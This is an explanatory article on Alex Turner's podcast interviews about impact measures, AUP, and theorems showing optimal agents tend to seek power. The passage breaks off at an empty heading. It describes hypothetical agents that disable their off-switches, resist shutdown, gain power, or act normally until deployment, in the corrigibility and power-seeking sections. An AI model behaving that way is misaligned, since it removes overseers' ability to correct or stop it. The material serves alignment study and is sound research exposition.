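# Alex Turner's interviews on AXRP and other podcasts

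## Turner's interviews and how he described his research

Alex Turner is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. He began with impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI from changing the world more than its task requires, and then proved theorems about when an AI's goals favour gaining power. From 2022 he and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, the view that a trained mind has many motivations that depend on the situation, rather than one fixed goal. In 2023 he helped popularise steering vectors, which change a language model's output by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. Turner gave two podcast interviews, four months apart, when his work on impact and power was well advanced but before the later projects began.

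### The recordings

The fuller interview is episode 11 of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, released on 25 September 2021. Its host, Daniel Filan, talks with researchers about their work and how it might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Turner was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, supervised by Prasad Tadepalli. He and Filan discussed two papers. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, by Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, proposes a way to limit an AI's side effects. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli, proves that in certain environments gaining power is optimal for most goals. Towards the end, they discussed how Turner works and what he wanted his research to achieve.

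The other interview, *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?*, came out on 19 January 2022 as episode 110 of the Towards Data Science podcast. It runs for 47 minutes. The host was Jeremie Harris, co-founder of an AI safety start-up called Gladstone. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had already selected the power-seeking paper as a spotlight, and Harris built the episode around it. He and Turner talk for about eleven minutes about how Turner entered the field and about two camps within alignment research, then for more than half an hour about the paper, its assumptions and the objections to it.

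Some episodes about Turner's ideas are easily mistaken for interviews with him. The guest on Towards Data Science's *New Research* (12 October 2022) was Edouard Harris, another founder of Gladstone, who had extended Turner's power-seeking work with experiments. AXRP's episode 22, on shard theory (15 June 2023), is an interview with Pope. Turner had not appeared on AXRP again as of episode 49, the latest at the end of June 2026.

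In a recording from 23 October 2026, Turner speaks at a summit that the Indian broadcaster NDTV held in New Delhi. He had left Google DeepMind by then. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) covers the warning he gave at the summit.

### The ideas the interviews assume

Turner and Filan use a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The example of a robot in a small building is enough to explain them.

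The robot starts in a hall. If it goes left, it enters a closet, where its run ends. If it goes right, it enters a lobby, and from there it can go to a library or a garden, where the run also ends. The rooms, the moves and the rules for which move leads where make up a Markov decision process (MDP), provided the robot always knows which room it is in. If it sees only part of its surroundings, the problem is harder and is called partially observable. Turner told Filan that he had some results for that case and wanted more.

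A reward function assigns a number to each room, such as 5 for the closet, 8 for the library, 2 for the garden and 0 for the lobby. A policy specifies what the robot does in each room, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. In Turner's papers from this period, the reward function represents the agent's goal, an interpretation he later rejected.

Most such models also discount the future. A reward that arrives one step later counts for only a fraction of its value, and the usual symbol for that fraction is γ (gamma). This matters for the Q-value, which measures how well the robot can do by its goal if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the hall there are two Q-values to compare:

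Q(hall, left) = 5

Q(hall, right) = 0 + γ × 8

The 0 is the lobby's reward and the 8 is the library's, since a robot that acts well from the lobby will skip the garden. If γ is 0.9, going right is worth 7.2 and the robot goes right. If γ is 0.5, the robot has the same goal but gives less weight to later rewards, so going right is worth only 4 and it takes the closet.

The rewards 2, 5 and 8 can be assigned to the closet, the library and the garden in six ways, each representing a different goal. With γ at 0.9, the robot goes right under four of the six goals, because in those four the 8 lies beyond the lobby. None of the goals gives the lobby itself any value, yet going there is best under most of them. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, in which the same intermediate step is useful for many different final goals. The effect also depends on how patient the robot is, and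 with γ at 0.5 it goes right under only two of the six.

A robot like this can go wrong in two ways, called failures of outer and inner alignment. Suppose the owner wants a book returned to the library and forgets to penalise knocking over the lamp in the lobby. A robot that perfectly maximises the objective she specified may still break the lamp. This is a failure of outer alignment, because she specified the wrong objective. Suppose instead that she specified the right objective, but the library door was green all through training and the robot learned to head for green doors. It will behave well until somebody paints the garden door green. This is a failure of inner alignment, because training produced a system with a different objective. Filan described a more worrying version, in which the system has a strange objective but acts as if it had a normal one until people deploy it.

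Turner thought inner alignment was the more pressing problem. He gave the example of an agent whose only goal is to see red forever. People know how to specify that goal using a webcam, but a trained agent might not pursue it. He found it very worrying that nobody could reliably produce an optimiser for even such a simple goal. Still, he did not want to specialise in inner alignment. He preferred research relevant to both problems, partly because it would probably remain useful if the field later found a better way to divide the subject.

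### Small examples and a list of open problems

When Filan asked what doing alignment research was like for him, Turner first described how he chose what to work on. He thought he had more of an instinct than his colleagues at Oregon State for noticing when a concept was confused or an important argument lacked detail. He was also drawn to some arguments because their conclusions were bad news. If an argument for AI risk held, he wanted to know which of its conditions he could avoid, and he spoke of trying to "drive a car through this argument".

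Once he has chosen a target, he looks for the most trivial example in which something still confuses him. The robot's building is one such example. Anyone can check all six goals by hand and see that the slogan "most goals favour keeping options open" leaves out patience as a condition.

Turner described a similar discovery. At one point in his work on instrumental convergence, he suspected that it had no deep explanation, only a collection of separate factors and empirical facts. This did not feel right to him, so he kept writing down small examples. From these he learned, among other things, that an agent's optimal policy and incentives change with the discount rate. He would then check whether each new insight helped him solve any problem on a list of those he had been unable to solve. If it didn't, he might return for a while to attainable utility preservation (AUP), his method for limiting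 side effects and the more conventional part of his thesis.

The general power-seeking result came out of this routine. For about a year, Turner tried every three months or so to generalize from very specific cases, and made no headway. He told Filan he came back "like three times" before he had the insight in the proper form. He did not say what had changed by the last attempt. The story is therefore decent evidence that persistence worked once, but weaker evidence that small examples helped, since he had presumably used them in the failed attempts too.

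The other habit he singled out was thinking from first principles. He assumed that alignment researchers had left a great deal unexamined because, he said, the field had plenty of smart people but not many people overall. So he approached a problem as he saw it, and it did not occur to him to first search the literature for an existing formal account of power or instrumental convergence. He expected this to remain a sound policy in alignment for at least several more years.

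The habit was a good bet for instrumental convergence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had written an earlier formal paper on the subject, which Turner mentioned to Filan, but they studied one kind of agent, whose goal is a sum over separate regions of the universe, and left most of the subject unexplored. The habit would be riskier on questions that border on economics or statistics, where an idea that seems new to an outsider has often been in the textbooks for decades.

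### What he wanted to show

Turner said in 2021 that his agenda was to explain in detail why expected utility maximisation is "just a bad idea" at the scale of AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level). An expected utility maximiser scores each possible outcome of an action, weights the scores by their probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. If the lobby door jams one time in four and leaves the robot with nothing, going right is worth three quarters of 7.2, or 5.4. The robot still goes right, because the closet is worth only 5.

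Turner thought papers at mainstream conferences might persuade people outside the field, though he did not think alignment researchers needed persuading. The work had also cleared up some of his own confusion about when to expect power-seeking. But he thought the main benefit was practical. Someone who is confident that one design will fail horribly, and wants to build another that won't, needs to understand exactly why the first would fail to tell whether the second avoids the same failure. Turner conceded that he had only contributed to the full argument, not established it.

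A researcher who starts from a conclusion risks no longer looking once the proofs come out as expected. Turner had some protection against this. He told Filan that the claim about power could have turned out false, and that it is false under some narrow conditions.

He also saw a gap that his own methods would not fill. He said the agenda would at some point have to deal with the abstractions in which people specify goals and agents think, and he expected it to "collide" there with the work of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies how minds compress the world into concepts. In the robot example, the building has three end rooms because somebody chose to describe it that way. If the description treated three shelves in the closet as separate places to end up, there would be five endings, three of them on the left, and a patient robot with a randomly chosen favourite would usually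 go left. The number of goals would change even though the building stayed the same, so a theorem that counts goals needs some account of which descriptions a real agent would use. Turner's list also included a related problem, goals defined over features of the world. His proofs modify one goal to get another, and the modified version of a feature-based goal may not be expressible in the same features.

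He also mentioned a possible connection to the study of training. If training roughly amounts to drawing a program at random from some distribution, and his theorems could describe that distribution, researchers might be able to put a lower limit on the chance of drawing a program that reasons towards harmful ends. He called this an intersection of ideas more than a clear research agenda.

### His own verdict in 2022

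Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and that year published a long account of the mistakes he thought he had made during its last four years. The account covers the period he had described to Filan, and it supports some parts of that description much better than others.

In 2022 Turner still favored small examples, and he urged people to tie their thinking to concrete cases, preferably ones that had really happened. When he could not give an example of an abstract claim he had just made, he concluded that he did not know what he was talking about.

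Turner told Filan that he simply looked at the world and attacked whatever came to mind, but a few months later he wrote that he had deferred too much. When a comment by a high-status person confused him, he had tended to assume that he was misreading it. He had also studied subjects such as topology partly because he felt in debt to better-read thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, though he had recognised that mistake by the summer of 2021. The two accounts are compatible if he felt free to judge for himself whether an argument about AI risk held, but much less free to decide that the people making it had framed the whole problem badly.

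Turner's most damaging admission, made in 2022, is that he stayed with clearly bounded work because proving new theorems felt good. He thought he should have dropped both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. In the summer of 2019, at the University of California, Berkeley, Filan had advised him to put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself it would be more sensible to read more papers first, which he called a rationalisation in 2022. His method could not have exposed this weakness in how he chose problems. A researcher can use a small example to check whether he understands a claim, but not whether the claim is worth a year of work, and if he works from a list of unsolved problems, he will keep returning to whatever he once put on it. Turner's three returns to the power-seeking result look like admirable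 persistence in the interview, but given what he said in 2022, they may also have been a way of staying on familiar ground.

One reason to discount Turner's self-criticism a little is that he wrote it when he was first excited about Pope's ideas, which he gave about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He noticed that he had become gloomier about the older approaches, including AUP, although the new ideas did not seem to include any specific objection to them. He thought this was because he had never had much hope for the older approaches and could admit it now that he had found another source of hope. He was still proud of the theorems, and wrote that instrumental convergence was no longer a mystery to him, as it had been in 2019.

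## September 2021: limiting an AI's side effects

The owner who forgot about the lamp could penalize the robot for breaking it, and then for breaking the vase beside it, but she would never finish the list. An impact measure replaces the list with a single general penalty. Turner gave Filan two reasons for wanting one. The practical reason was that a robot surrounded by breakable things should do its job without breaking them, and without much extra work for its designer. The more ambitious reason was that even if nobody can write down everything people want from an AGI, it might still do something useful with a rough objective if it also had to leave most of the world alone. By September 2021 Turner was no longer very excited about using impact measures for AGI.

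Earlier impact measures mostly penalised an agent for changing features of its surroundings or for making some states of the world unreachable. Turner instead considered what the agent could still achieve. On his view, a bomb that goes off in an empty desert has little impact, even if it moves a lot of sand, because it doesn't ruin anyone's plans.

Turner also thought of goal-setting as something people do repeatedly. They specify a goal, watch the agent pursue it, notice a mistake and correct the goal. The correction helps little if the agent has already smashed the equipment that the right goal requires. The first goal need not be perfect if the agent remains able to pursue other goals. Turner told Filan that he considered this framing the paper's second big contribution, alongside the method.

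### The formula and the crate

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the task reward and subtract a penalty:

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it is considering and ∅ is doing nothing. R is the task reward. Each Qᵢ is the Q-value for one auxiliary goal, which is used only to measure the agent's abilities. The vertical bars make a gain in ability count as much as a loss. Dividing by Scale turns the total change into a fraction of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that fraction counts against the task reward.

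In one of the paper's test environments, a crate stands between the agent and the place it must reach. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, and the agent can never get it out again. A slightly longer route avoids this. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with the following invented Q-values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push crate into corner | Take a step of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
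| A | 10 | 2 | 9.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Total change | 0 | 13 | 0.9 |

Scale is 10 + 6 + 4, or 20. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, pushing the crate into the corner incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 13/20, or about 0.44. Each step of the detour incurs about 0.03. Arriving earns a reward of 1 but ends the run, after which the agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals. Arriving therefore incurs the full penalty of 0.67, leaving 0.33. If the detour takes four steps, it totals 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.21. The short route totals at most 0.33 − 0.44 = −0.11, so the agent takes the detour, even though no one specified that a stuck crate is bad.

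Goal C became easier once the crate was in the corner, and the formula penalises that change too. Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses because they had shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch an agent off, it will be unable to achieve anything if it does nothing, so escaping raises its ability to achieve almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape.

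### Five small tests

The formula compares each action with doing nothing, but designers can define that baseline in several ways. If they compare the present with the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty whenever the hands of a clock move. If they compare it with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase might then destroy it to make the two worlds match. Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at every step.

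The method needs a further adjustment to catch delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut off in two steps unless it disables a switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so there is hardly any difference between disabling and waiting in a one-step comparison. The planning agents in the paper therefore used rollouts, which compare taking an action and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout.

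The researchers tested these choices in five tiny grid environments, with runs of at most 20 steps and 30 auxiliary goals drawn at random for each trial. The agent should avoid trapping the crate or bumping into a pacing person, and it should leave its off-switch working. It should also not put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. "Yes" marks the best available outcome.

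| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
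| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability, a rival to AUP, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner and colleagues traced its failures to its baseline and to penalising only losses of reachability, and they expected it to pass every test if it used AUP's choices for both. Its failures are therefore weak evidence against measuring reachable states, and the table is better evidence for AUP's two choices than for measuring goals instead.

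The number of auxiliary goals was more surprising, because five random ones were enough to protect the crate. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous random sample before one of the goals happened to protect the crate.

### A larger and messier world

The grid environments had a few dozen states each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignores. The researchers scored side effects by how much the final green cells differed from those that would have been there without the agent.

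A random reward for every state was no longer practical, so the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to achieve it, then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million. The comparison below is with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

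| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% as many |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |

Turner told Filan that AUP was attractive partly because it needed only one uninformative auxiliary goal even in a large world, and partly because the agent sometimes did better at its task than one trained on the task alone. The advantage varied considerably. The researchers had tuned their settings on the easy levels, and in a separate run on other sets of easy levels, the default version earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half its side effects. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did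 in two of the tasks. But agents trained with that penalty earned less reward, and usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random.

Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, even though adding goals had helped in the small grids. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so nearly any single goal can be used to detect the damage. This would explain why one goal is enough, but not why eight are worse, which they left open.

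### Why random goals, and whose abilities

Filan asked why preserving an agent's ability to do random things should protect anything people care about. Turner said that when he wrote the paper in 2019 he had no formal answer, only the intuition that abilities tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. He began his work on power largely to find out what about the world makes this true.

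The auxiliary goals can be random, but they must be defined in suitable terms. Filan gave the example of a room full of gas, where people might care about temperature and pressure but not about the position of every molecule. Turner replied that the goals should use the same kinds of terms as the useful part of the task, such as objects and their features. He agreed that this was roughly where human values had to enter AUP, at least in modest applications. The designer has to provide a description of the world that includes objects such as vases, but does not have to specify that vases matter.

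Filan then pointed out that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer put it on her table, not because the robot has lost some option. He asked why Turner would measure the robot's abilities rather than hers. Turner said that convenience was a big part of the reason, since a designer knows which actions a robot can take, while a person's possible actions are very hard to specify. He also argued that if she can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much she has lost.

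The argument assumes that the robot's abilities track hers, and Turner admitted that they sometimes don't. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than she can. The argument also assumes that she stays in control. Filan suggested that AUP is therefore more useful the more corrigible the agent already is, and Turner agreed. An agent that nobody can correct might keep doing a modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely. A later paper on AI systems that learn to care for others, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), contrasts its own focus on harm to the recipient with AUP's protection of the agent's own options.

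### What counts as doing nothing

AUP needs a default, which some environments lack. Turner described an agent moving down a branching tree, where it can't stand still and every step closes off some branches. He also expected trouble wherever an agent has to make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on goals nobody has given it yet. His best explanation was that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal people later settle on, though he remembered concluding that this was incomplete.

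Turner suggested that in a small world with no default, the default could be whatever most increases the agent's power. Filan objected that in the real world this would mean accumulating resources, which doesn't sound much like inaction. Turner agreed that it would suit only limited environments, such as the one with the crate. They also considered having the agent only maintain its power, which Turner thought was probably better in general.

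He expected both versions to fail the sushi conveyor test. In this test, an agent with nothing to gain stands beside a conveyor belt, and a dish will fall off the end unless the agent intervenes. The agent should leave the dish alone, but taking it would keep more options open. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) ran a version in which a person eats the dish at the end of the belt. Their agents received a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks. An agent with exactly computed bonuses interfered in every run without a baseline of inaction, but never interfered with the baseline in place.

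A harder case is an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent must leave a house to reach a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, once the door is open, the vase breaks by default. The agent gets no penalty for leaving the door open, but it does get one for closing it, because that changes what the agent can achieve. Turner added that rollouts make this worse. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the penalty is calculated as if it will do nothing afterwards, and it is penalized again if it closes the door and saves the vase.

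Turner had chosen the stepwise baseline partly so that people's reactions would become part of the new default. If people dislike what the agent has done and step in, the agent should not count their intervention as damage to undo. But the formula does not distinguish people from the wind, and he told Filan he knew of no cleaner way to separate them that would keep the benefit without this failure.

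Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the same baseline led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Filan gave a more alarming example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, to keep the world the same. A baseline therefore needs to encourage an agent to undo some effects, such as opening the door, but not others, such as curing cancer.

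Filan offered two ways to separate the cases. The designer might distinguish effects that pass through people from effects that pass through things like the wind. Or she might distinguish steps towards the task, such as opening the door, from the result she wanted. Turner could imagine either working well enough for practical purposes, but he expected both to get messy as general solutions and to leave edge cases for an agent to exploit. He did not think he understood the underlying problem well enough to say whether a clean solution existed.

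Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the task reward to make this distinction. If an agent earns its reward once, for taking the vase off the belt, it can put the vase back and keep the reward. If it earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, it loses future reward by putting the vase back. By the same reasoning, an agent should earn its reward for cured patients who stay alive, not for curing them. This seems the most promising of the three suggestions, because it asks designers to describe only what they want done. It would still fail if they described the achievement badly, and impact measures are supposed to limit the harm from that kind of mistake.

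### Why he doubted it for very capable AI

Turner's main worry about powerful systems was what would happen if AUP worked. He asked Filan to imagine an AGI with a knob that sets how much impact it may have. Firms would gain by turning the knob up a little further than their competitors. Many firms would decide independently, so the least cautious could cause a disaster on its own. In the procedure suggested in the 2019 paper, designers start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent becomes useful. That is sensible in a laboratory, but competing firms could easily end up racing to lower the penalty, as Turner feared.

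He also noted that AUP does not address inner alignment, since it improves only the objective that people specify. His objection to building a very capable agent as a maximiser applied to AUP too, because he thought the best outcome would be catastrophic for nearly all objectives.

With such an agent, he told Filan, the greatest loss would come from the AI taking power rather than from broken vases. He saw some chance that penalizing large increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal could work while still letting it make widgets, but he was leaning against there being a clean way to do this. In earlier essays, he had given a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for subhuman agents across an extremely wide range of real tasks, but only a 25% chance that there is a simple formula that would prevent catastrophes.

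His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still investigates whether people could build smart agents with limited impact before fully solving alignment. It demonstrates AUP in toy gridworlds and environments based on the Game of Life, so the results do not resolve his doubts about far more capable systems.

### Corrigibility

Turner distinguished two meanings of corrigibility. One is that people can physically switch an agent off, perhaps along with any agents it has made. The other is that the agent does not manipulate them into leaving it on. He thought some variants of AUP could help a lot with switching agents off in some settings. In the off-switch test, an agent that stays on can do far more than one that accepts shutdown, so staying on carries a heavy penalty. But without rollouts, the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and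 at those values no agent ever finished its task.

AUP does little about manipulation, except where an agent would manipulate people to gain power. In 2018 Turner had considered a more elaborate default, in which the agent presses a button asking its engineers to inspect its plan and then waits for a month or two. If the engineers would dislike the plan, they would shut the agent down, so going ahead without asking them would bring a large penalty. By 2021 he had not thought about such schemes for a while, and he told Filan that nobody should call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

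### From household robots to language models

In October 2024 Turner looked back fondly on this work and called its suggested uses quaint. He had expected AGI to take longer and to come through robotics and reinforcement learning, but AI instead learned language, and with it many of the concepts people use. He thought a robot built on a language model would hardly think that its owner wanted a clean floor even if it meant breaking her vases. It was more likely to break one by accident, because it had mispredicted the effects of its movements. AUP would not help much there, since an agent that doesn't foresee the breakage won't foresee the penalty for it either.

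He wrote that the work had not yet mattered for AGI, but he could imagine using AUP to train language-model agents to check with people before taking high-impact actions. He added that simply asking the agent to check in might be enough.

Developers have mostly taken other approaches. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that let an agent take risky actions with simulated tools, and software guards that block hard-to-reverse actions. AUP has had less influence, mainly as a component of new designs. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five ranked goals: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing its task. The low-impact goal adapts AUP to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world, by comparing the agent's expectations before and after an action.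 In Turner's formula a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, but Nayebi sets the weights so that it cannot. The truthfulness goal also covers part of the manipulation problem that AUP leaves open. Nayebi proves theorems about the design and offers them as guidance for building language-model assistants.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method closer to AUP on language-model agents. Like AUP's, their penalty sums absolute differences from a cautious default, but it uses scores from other models instead of Q-values. They also adjusted λ automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one, to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a target. In a text adventure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for problems such as harm and dishonesty. Without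 the penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average game reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% with no measurable loss of reward, which averaged 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5.

This version no longer measures what the agent could achieve, so it does not test Turner's idea that random goals can protect human ones. It also needs a judgement after each action of whether something bad happened. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average rate. Designers no longer have to guess λ, which adjusts automatically, but they still have to choose the target, and competitors would have the same reason to loosen it as to turn up Turner's knob.

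## September 2021 to January 2022: why many goals favour gaining power

Turner worked through tiny MDPs, checking what AUP would do in each, to find out why random goals protect vases under the method. He told Filan he realised that an answer would also be relevant to instrumental convergence. Dying seems bad under almost any goal, and he wanted to know whether and when this was formally true.

He also saw a gap in a common argument for AI risk. According to Goodhart's law, anyone who optimises a stand-in for what they want should expect to get less of what they want. Turner accepted this, but in his view it did not explain why a slightly wrong goal would kill everyone rather than lead to a slightly disappointing result. He thought power-seeking was a big part of the explanation.

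### Defining power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect under goal R, starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front converts the total over all future steps into a per-step value.

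Suppose the robot can go left to a closet or right to a lobby that leads to a kitchen, a library and a garden. The robot stays in whichever end room it reaches and collects that room's reward at every step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the closet's power is 1/2, the average of one draw. The lobby's power is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, because the robot can pick the best of three rooms. Going right is therefore power-seeking compared with going left.

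These figures depend on how one draws the goals. If the only possible goal were to sit in the closet, the closet would have more power than the lobby. Oliver Habryka raised this problem after a short talk that Turner gave in June 2020 under his username, TurnTrout. Turner answered by assuming a neutral distribution, in which no state is more likely than another to be rewarding. In *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Quinn presents another interview with Turner, recorded for the Technical AI Safety Podcast, about a version of the paper that still relied on neutral distributions. Turner and his colleagues no longer needed them in the final version.

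### Counting goals

Their method starts with any goal and rearranges its rewards among the states in every possible way. Going right "tends to" be optimal if, for every starting goal, at least as many rearrangements favour right as left. In the interview, Filan described this more loosely as an average over a distribution of goals.

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end rooms. A very patient robot cares only about where it ends up, so it heads for the room with the highest reward. That room is the closet in 6 cases and one of the three rooms beyond the lobby in the other 18.

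Swapping rewards gives the same result without a list of all 24:

| Goal | Closet | Library | Garden | Kitchen | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| Swap closet and library | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| Swap closet and garden | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 | Right |
| Swap closet and kitchen | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | Right |

Swapping the closet's reward with the library's turns every goal that favours left into one that favours right. Different goals remain different after the swap, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left, whatever the four numbers are. In larger environments, the swap exchanges whole sets of states.

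### What the environment must look like

The swap works only if the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left. Turner and colleagues prove one theorem for environments in which the copy is exact, including everything that happens along the way. In Turner's example, a person needs things from the grocery store. She can phone a friend and ask for a lift, or tell him to get out of her life. If she insults him, she can't get the lift, but she can still do everything else she could have done. Most goals therefore favour staying on good terms, however patient she is. Turner called the requirement delicate because the theorem does not apply if the copy differs even slightly.

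Another theorem is easier to apply but covers only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. Nothing temporary matters to such an agent, so only the final states, or the loops it could settle into, have to match. In Turner's example, Pac-Man is about to run into a ghost. If he does, he stays on one game-over screen forever, but if he avoids it, he can reach thousands of other endings. If a goal ranks death by this ghost highest, swapping the reward for that death with the reward for, say, dying on level 53 produces a goal that favours staying alive. Most goals therefore favour survival, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own scoring.

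The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which these models usually represent as a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

The result is not true by definition. Turner asked Filan to imagine someone with a device that can teleport them anywhere on Earth except one place, who could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade adds power, but for most destinations it wastes time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random goals.

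### A single game-over screen

Filan noticed that the Pac-Man argument depends on what the game shows at the end. If the final screen includes the score, there are many possible endings. If it shows only "game over", every death leads to the same ending, so staying alive doesn't give a far-sighted agent more endings to choose from.

Turner agreed that with one game-over screen, agents that maximise average reward would not necessarily tend to prefer survival. He said he had been tempted to adjust the example until they did, but the result was simply how instrumental convergence worked in this setting. The paper's own example holds because Turner and colleagues specify that the screen shows the game's final configuration.

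Filan suggested that these far-sighted agents were a bad model of how smart agents would behave, and Turner again agreed. He proposed looking at agents that care a good deal about the future but don't weight all points in time equally. He also suspected that an approximate match between sets of options would be enough for a slightly weaker conclusion, since changing one probability by 0.0001 should not overturn the result, but the paper lists "almost similar" sets of options as future work. Without a proof, anyone applying the theorems to a real environment has to argue separately that its irregularities don't matter.

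### The limits he stated

Turner told Filan that the paper alone should not significantly change people's views of real-world AI risk. It covers optimal policies, which no real system follows, and agents that see the whole state of their world. Assuming optimality also distorts the idea of power. By the paper's definition, everyone has the power to win the lottery, because some policy buys the right ticket. Filan added that an agent told to calculate digits of pi would seem to need more computers, yet the optimal policy is to write down the correct digits. Turner thought this problem arose partly because the models leave out agents that reason about their own thinking.

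The tendency also disappears if goals can range over entire histories of actions and observations, at least in a deterministic world. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right three times. There are eight possible sequences, four of them starting with left, and each produces one history. If a goal can give any value to any history, exactly as many goals favour starting with left as with right. This is true even if going left switches the agent off, because the formal count still treats its later actions as distinct, although they have no effect. But if goals depend only on what the agent observes, the four histories after shutdown merge into one, while the four on the right can remain distinct. Turner said that these narrower goals produce very strong instrumental convergence. His conclusion is therefore about both how people specify goals and how agents pursue them.

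Filan asked why his own ideal goal for an AI should be an exception to the rule that most goals favour power. Turner said it might not be, because an agent could seek power and use it well. He thought relatively few of the goals that lead an agent to seek power would also lead it to use that power for people's benefit.

### Agents that seek approval

Turner was drawn to Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes whichever action a trained model predicts a person would most approve of. It grades the action itself rather than searching for the best outcome, and Turner thought that without further assumptions there was no instrumental convergence for such agents.

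Filan objected that people approve of actions that help achieve their goals, so a good model of approval might just be a Q-value. Turner replied that people don't recognise many power-seeking plans as good, and would reject others because of their own values. He conceded that an agent searching for the most approved action could still gain more power than the person would have gained alone, and he did not claim to have made the full case. Filan's objection seems right mathematically, since a Q-value is also a grade for an action. Turner's case then depends on how people judge plans, and it becomes weaker if an AI helps them see what each plan would lead to.

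### Whether power is zero-sum

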